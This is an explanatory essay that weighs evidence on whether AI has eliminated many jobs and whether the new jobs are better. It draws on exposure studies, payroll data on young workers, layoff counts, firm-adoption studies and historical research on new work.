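The share offerings explain less, because a planned offering could encourage either tone. Investors might pay more for a company that seemed likely to take over half of office work, or they might fear the political reaction. Anthropic was reportedly preparing an offering too when Amodei returned to his warnings in June. Commercial pressure probably helps explain why Altman stressed his good news so heavily that spring, but he still told business students in October that AI would take over wide swaths of current jobs.

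## Have many jobs gone, and are the new ones better?

Altman's two claims to ABC need different evidence. To show that AI has eliminated a lot of current jobs, someone would have to estimate how many lost jobs would still exist without it. The unemployment rate alone can't show this, because people who lose a job to AI may soon find another. Showing that the new jobs are better would require identifying them, comparing their pay, security and daily work with those of the old jobs, and finding out who got them.

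### Exposure and displacement

An early and much-quoted figure came from OpenAI in the same week as the interview. *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, estimated that about 19 percent of American workers had jobs with at least half their tasks exposed to language models. A task counted as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without making the result worse. Exposure therefore describes what the technology could do, not whether employers will use it or whether anyone will lose a job if they do.

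One reason is that a job is more than its tasks. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), OpenAI's later attempt to improve on measures of exposure, gives the example of court reporters. They rank in the top five on some of those measures, but most jurisdictions still require a person to certify each transcript. AI can also write a teacher's lesson plans, but someone still has to be in the classroom.

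Cheaper output can also raise demand, as in the Jevons paradox. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for a service by 10 percent and the price falls by the same amount. If customers then buy 15 percent more, the service needs 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035 times as much labour, and employment rises by 3.5 percent. If they buy only 4 percent more, it needs 0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936 times as much, and employment falls by 6.4 percent. Richmond puts graphic designers and software developers among the occupations where demand responds most to price. Teachers are close to the second case, where demand rises too little to offset the labour saved.

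Richmond sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by whether AI could do much of the work, whether the work would still require a person, and whether demand would grow enough to make up for higher productivity. The table shows each category's share of jobs and the unemployment rate among people whose current or most recent job is in that category.

| Category | Share of jobs | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
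|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganize, possibly with fewer workers | 24% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

Unemployment rose most in the category where AI should matter least, so AI is unlikely to explain much of the overall rise.

The shares are less precise than they look, and Richmond says they are not forecasts of job losses. They rely on OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, for ratings of how far each occupation needs a human worker and for rough estimates of how demand would respond to lower prices. The measure also leaves out some customers' preference for dealing with a person, which was Altman's main reason for becoming more optimistic in 2026, so customer service may look more vulnerable than it is.

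Richmond estimated from work-related use of ChatGPT in late 2025 that AI had reached about 24 percent of working time in the high-risk jobs, although it could in theory affect 90 percent. The estimate covers only consumer use of one company's product, so the true figure is probably higher. But the gap between actual and possible use is large enough to help explain why those jobs had not disappeared.

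### The gap among young workers

The most detailed evidence of losses comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, mainly using the ratings from OpenAI's 2023 paper.

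The researchers found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose about 6 percent between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people their age in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

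This 19 percent, which is unrelated to the 19 percent in OpenAI's paper, measures how far young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups fell behind that in the other three. Employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed groups, from 100 to 89, and grew by about 10 percent in the others, to 110. Dividing 89 by 110 gives 0.81, a gap of 19 percent. The gap would be the same if exposed employment had fallen from 100 to 81 while the other groups stayed at 100, or if it had stayed at 100 while the others rose to about 123. The last case would involve no net job loss, so the 19 percent is not the share of jobs that disappeared.

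About half of the actual gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed work. Some of that growth may be people who couldn't find more exposed work, such as a graduate who can't get a programming job and takes a less exposed one, which raises employment in the comparison group.

Even the 11 percent fall doesn't measure how many people lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young workers, which makes it harder to find a first job, rather than from more of them leaving. Because workers age out of this group when they turn 26, it can shrink without any layoffs if firms don't hire enough new workers to replace them.

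There are good reasons to suspect AI. The gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent a year later, long after interest rates had peaked. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations doesn't eliminate it. The declines are mostly in jobs where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with their work. Neither high interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

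*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, also gives reasons for doubt. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. It also shrinks after accounting for education, but that result is hard to interpret because AI may affect graduates by doing what they learned in college. The summary does not claim to estimate AI's effect. AI probably explains some of the gap, but how much is unknown.

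Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that in France, too, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

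In a headline in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, Rahmoune (2026) says that AI "destroyed" 75,000 permanent jobs a year. This is misleading because fewer contracts were ending too. If a firm of 100 people loses and replaces 20 of them one year and 15 the next, its hiring falls by a quarter but it still employs 100 people. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms.

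Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's Peter McCrory looked at unemployment instead and found no relative increase among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. McCrory also pointed out that there was no occupation in which Claude handled every task. His finding is compatible with the Stanford one. Unemployment figures by occupation, like those in Richmond's table, classify people by their last job, so they miss graduates who have never had a job. McCrory's analysis probably misses them too.

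In a survey described by the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, executives reported that AI had had little effect on employment so far but expected it to lower headcount by 1.2 percent over three years. A cut of that size across the 148 million jobs in Richmond's framework would be nearly 1.8 million jobs, which many people would call "a lot".

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

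Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. It counted 75,321 in November 2026, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts, or 28 percent, according to a Chinese summary of the same report, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was more than 16 times the October figure. From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025).

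The increase is steep, but announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 percent over the same period, to 692,510. The cuts blamed on AI this year equal about 0.1 percent of the jobs in Richmond's framework. The wider labour market was also fairly strong. Blake (2026) reports in *List of companies laying off employees in December* that American employers added 165,000 jobs in October and unemployment was 4.1 percent. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) adds in *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* that claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969.

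Challenger's AI figures depend on the reasons employers give, so AI washing can inflate them. A company cutting staff because sales are weak or it hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. The economist Till von Wachter told Fortune (2026) that AI's true role in layoffs had been "notoriously hard" to pin down.

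Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests a partial test of whether the company can name the work that AI will change. If it can't, its plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting. Procter & Gamble, one of the companies that tied cuts to AI and automation in November, passes because it named its product-supply workforce. But it plans to make these cuts by 2030, and much supply-chain automation may have little to do with the kind of AI Altman was discussing.

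The count may also be too low. A firm that uses AI and stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of the change came from reduced hiring. Some employers may avoid mentioning AI because the public dislikes it. The count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the jobs that AI has eliminated.

### Do firms that adopt AI hire more?

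Altman said in 2026 that among the companies he knew, those that had adopted AI the most were also hiring the most. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens found something similar across 21,559 American firms in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). They combined payment records from Ramp, which handles companies' spending, with career histories that Revelio Labs collects from online professional profiles.

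In the study, a firm counted as an AI adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The heavy adopters, the third that spent the most on AI per employee, had 10.2 percent more staff over the two years after adoption than the comparison firms, and 12 percent more entry-level staff. The other two thirds showed no detectable change.

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did were already larger, more technical and faster growing. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared them with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did so at a similar intensity. This accounts for many lasting differences between firms that buy AI and firms that never do, but not for why a firm buys it when it does. A startup that has just raised money may subscribe to AI tools and hire 20 people in the same month, without either decision causing the other.

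The payroll company Gusto found that small businesses using AI grew their headcount about 7 percent more than non-users in their first year of using it. Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026) quotes Gusto's warning that early adopters "may differ in ways we can't observe". The French finding of no difference in total staff is another reason to doubt that using AI generally makes firms grow.

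Even if AI did cause the growth, its net effect on employment could be zero. One firm might grow from 100 workers to 110 by taking customers from a rival that shrinks to 90. Staff numbers also leave out freelancers. Kharazian and colleagues describe earlier work by Stevens, which found that firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers later cut that spending and adopted AI more intensively. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent only about three cents more on AI. This is more direct evidence that AI replaces paid workers than the layoff count, and a firm can stop using a freelancer without announcing a job cut.

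The rise in entry-level staff is hard to reconcile with the view that AI caused the gap among young Americans. If AI replaces beginners, the firms that use it most should employ fewer of them. But those firms may be growing so fast that they need more staff at every level, while slower-growing firms cut back on hiring. Revelio also defines entry-level staff by seniority rather than age, so the two studies cover slightly different groups.

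### What "better" would mean

The heavy adopters hired more people in engineering, sales, customer service and other roles, but this does not mean the jobs are better. Most are probably of kinds that already existed. The best historical evidence on new kinds of job is *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. *New Frontiers* traced new American job titles over eight decades and found that most people now work in specialties that appeared after 1940.

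This supports Altman's expectation that new jobs will appear, but it less clearly supports his claim that they can be better. Between 1940 and 1980, new work was mostly in middle-paid factory and office occupations. Since 1980, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. A clerk who lost a job in the later period would have found less new work at similar pay. The new jobs also arrived over decades, while Altman worried that AI could change work within a single decade.

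Autor and his co-authors also found that innovations lead to new work when they make workers' output more valuable, but slow its creation when they automate workers' tasks. Automation's negative effect on demand for labour has grown since about 1980, while the positive effect of the other innovations has not. AI can have both effects, and Kharazian and colleagues call it an open question whether new work will absorb displaced workers this time.

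People who lose their jobs may do badly even when others find better ones. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, examines long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms. Their long-term losses averaged 25 percent of earnings a year, and even those who found work at similar firms had substantial losses. These workers had spent years with one employer in a region with declining industries, so the figure may be too high for a young office worker today. But it suggests that an older worker's new job is often worse than the old one.

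Recent studies of AI mostly count workers, so they don't show whether the jobs AI creates are well paid or secure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, had adjusted much less than employment. Their data cover existing occupations and give no sign yet that AI is raising pay in them.

Some anecdotes about how AI changes the content of work are hopeful. Andy Challenger told Human Resources Director about a large company where AI answers employees' routine questions about their benefits, which leaves human resources staff more time to talk to people about their careers. That sounds like a better job, but the account comes from an adviser to employers, not from the staff.

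The gains so far seem to be going to experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend on know-how gained through practice, and fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Beginners usually acquire that know-how in their first jobs. If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, experienced workers will be harder to find in the 2030s, and fewer of today's graduates will qualify for any better jobs AI creates.
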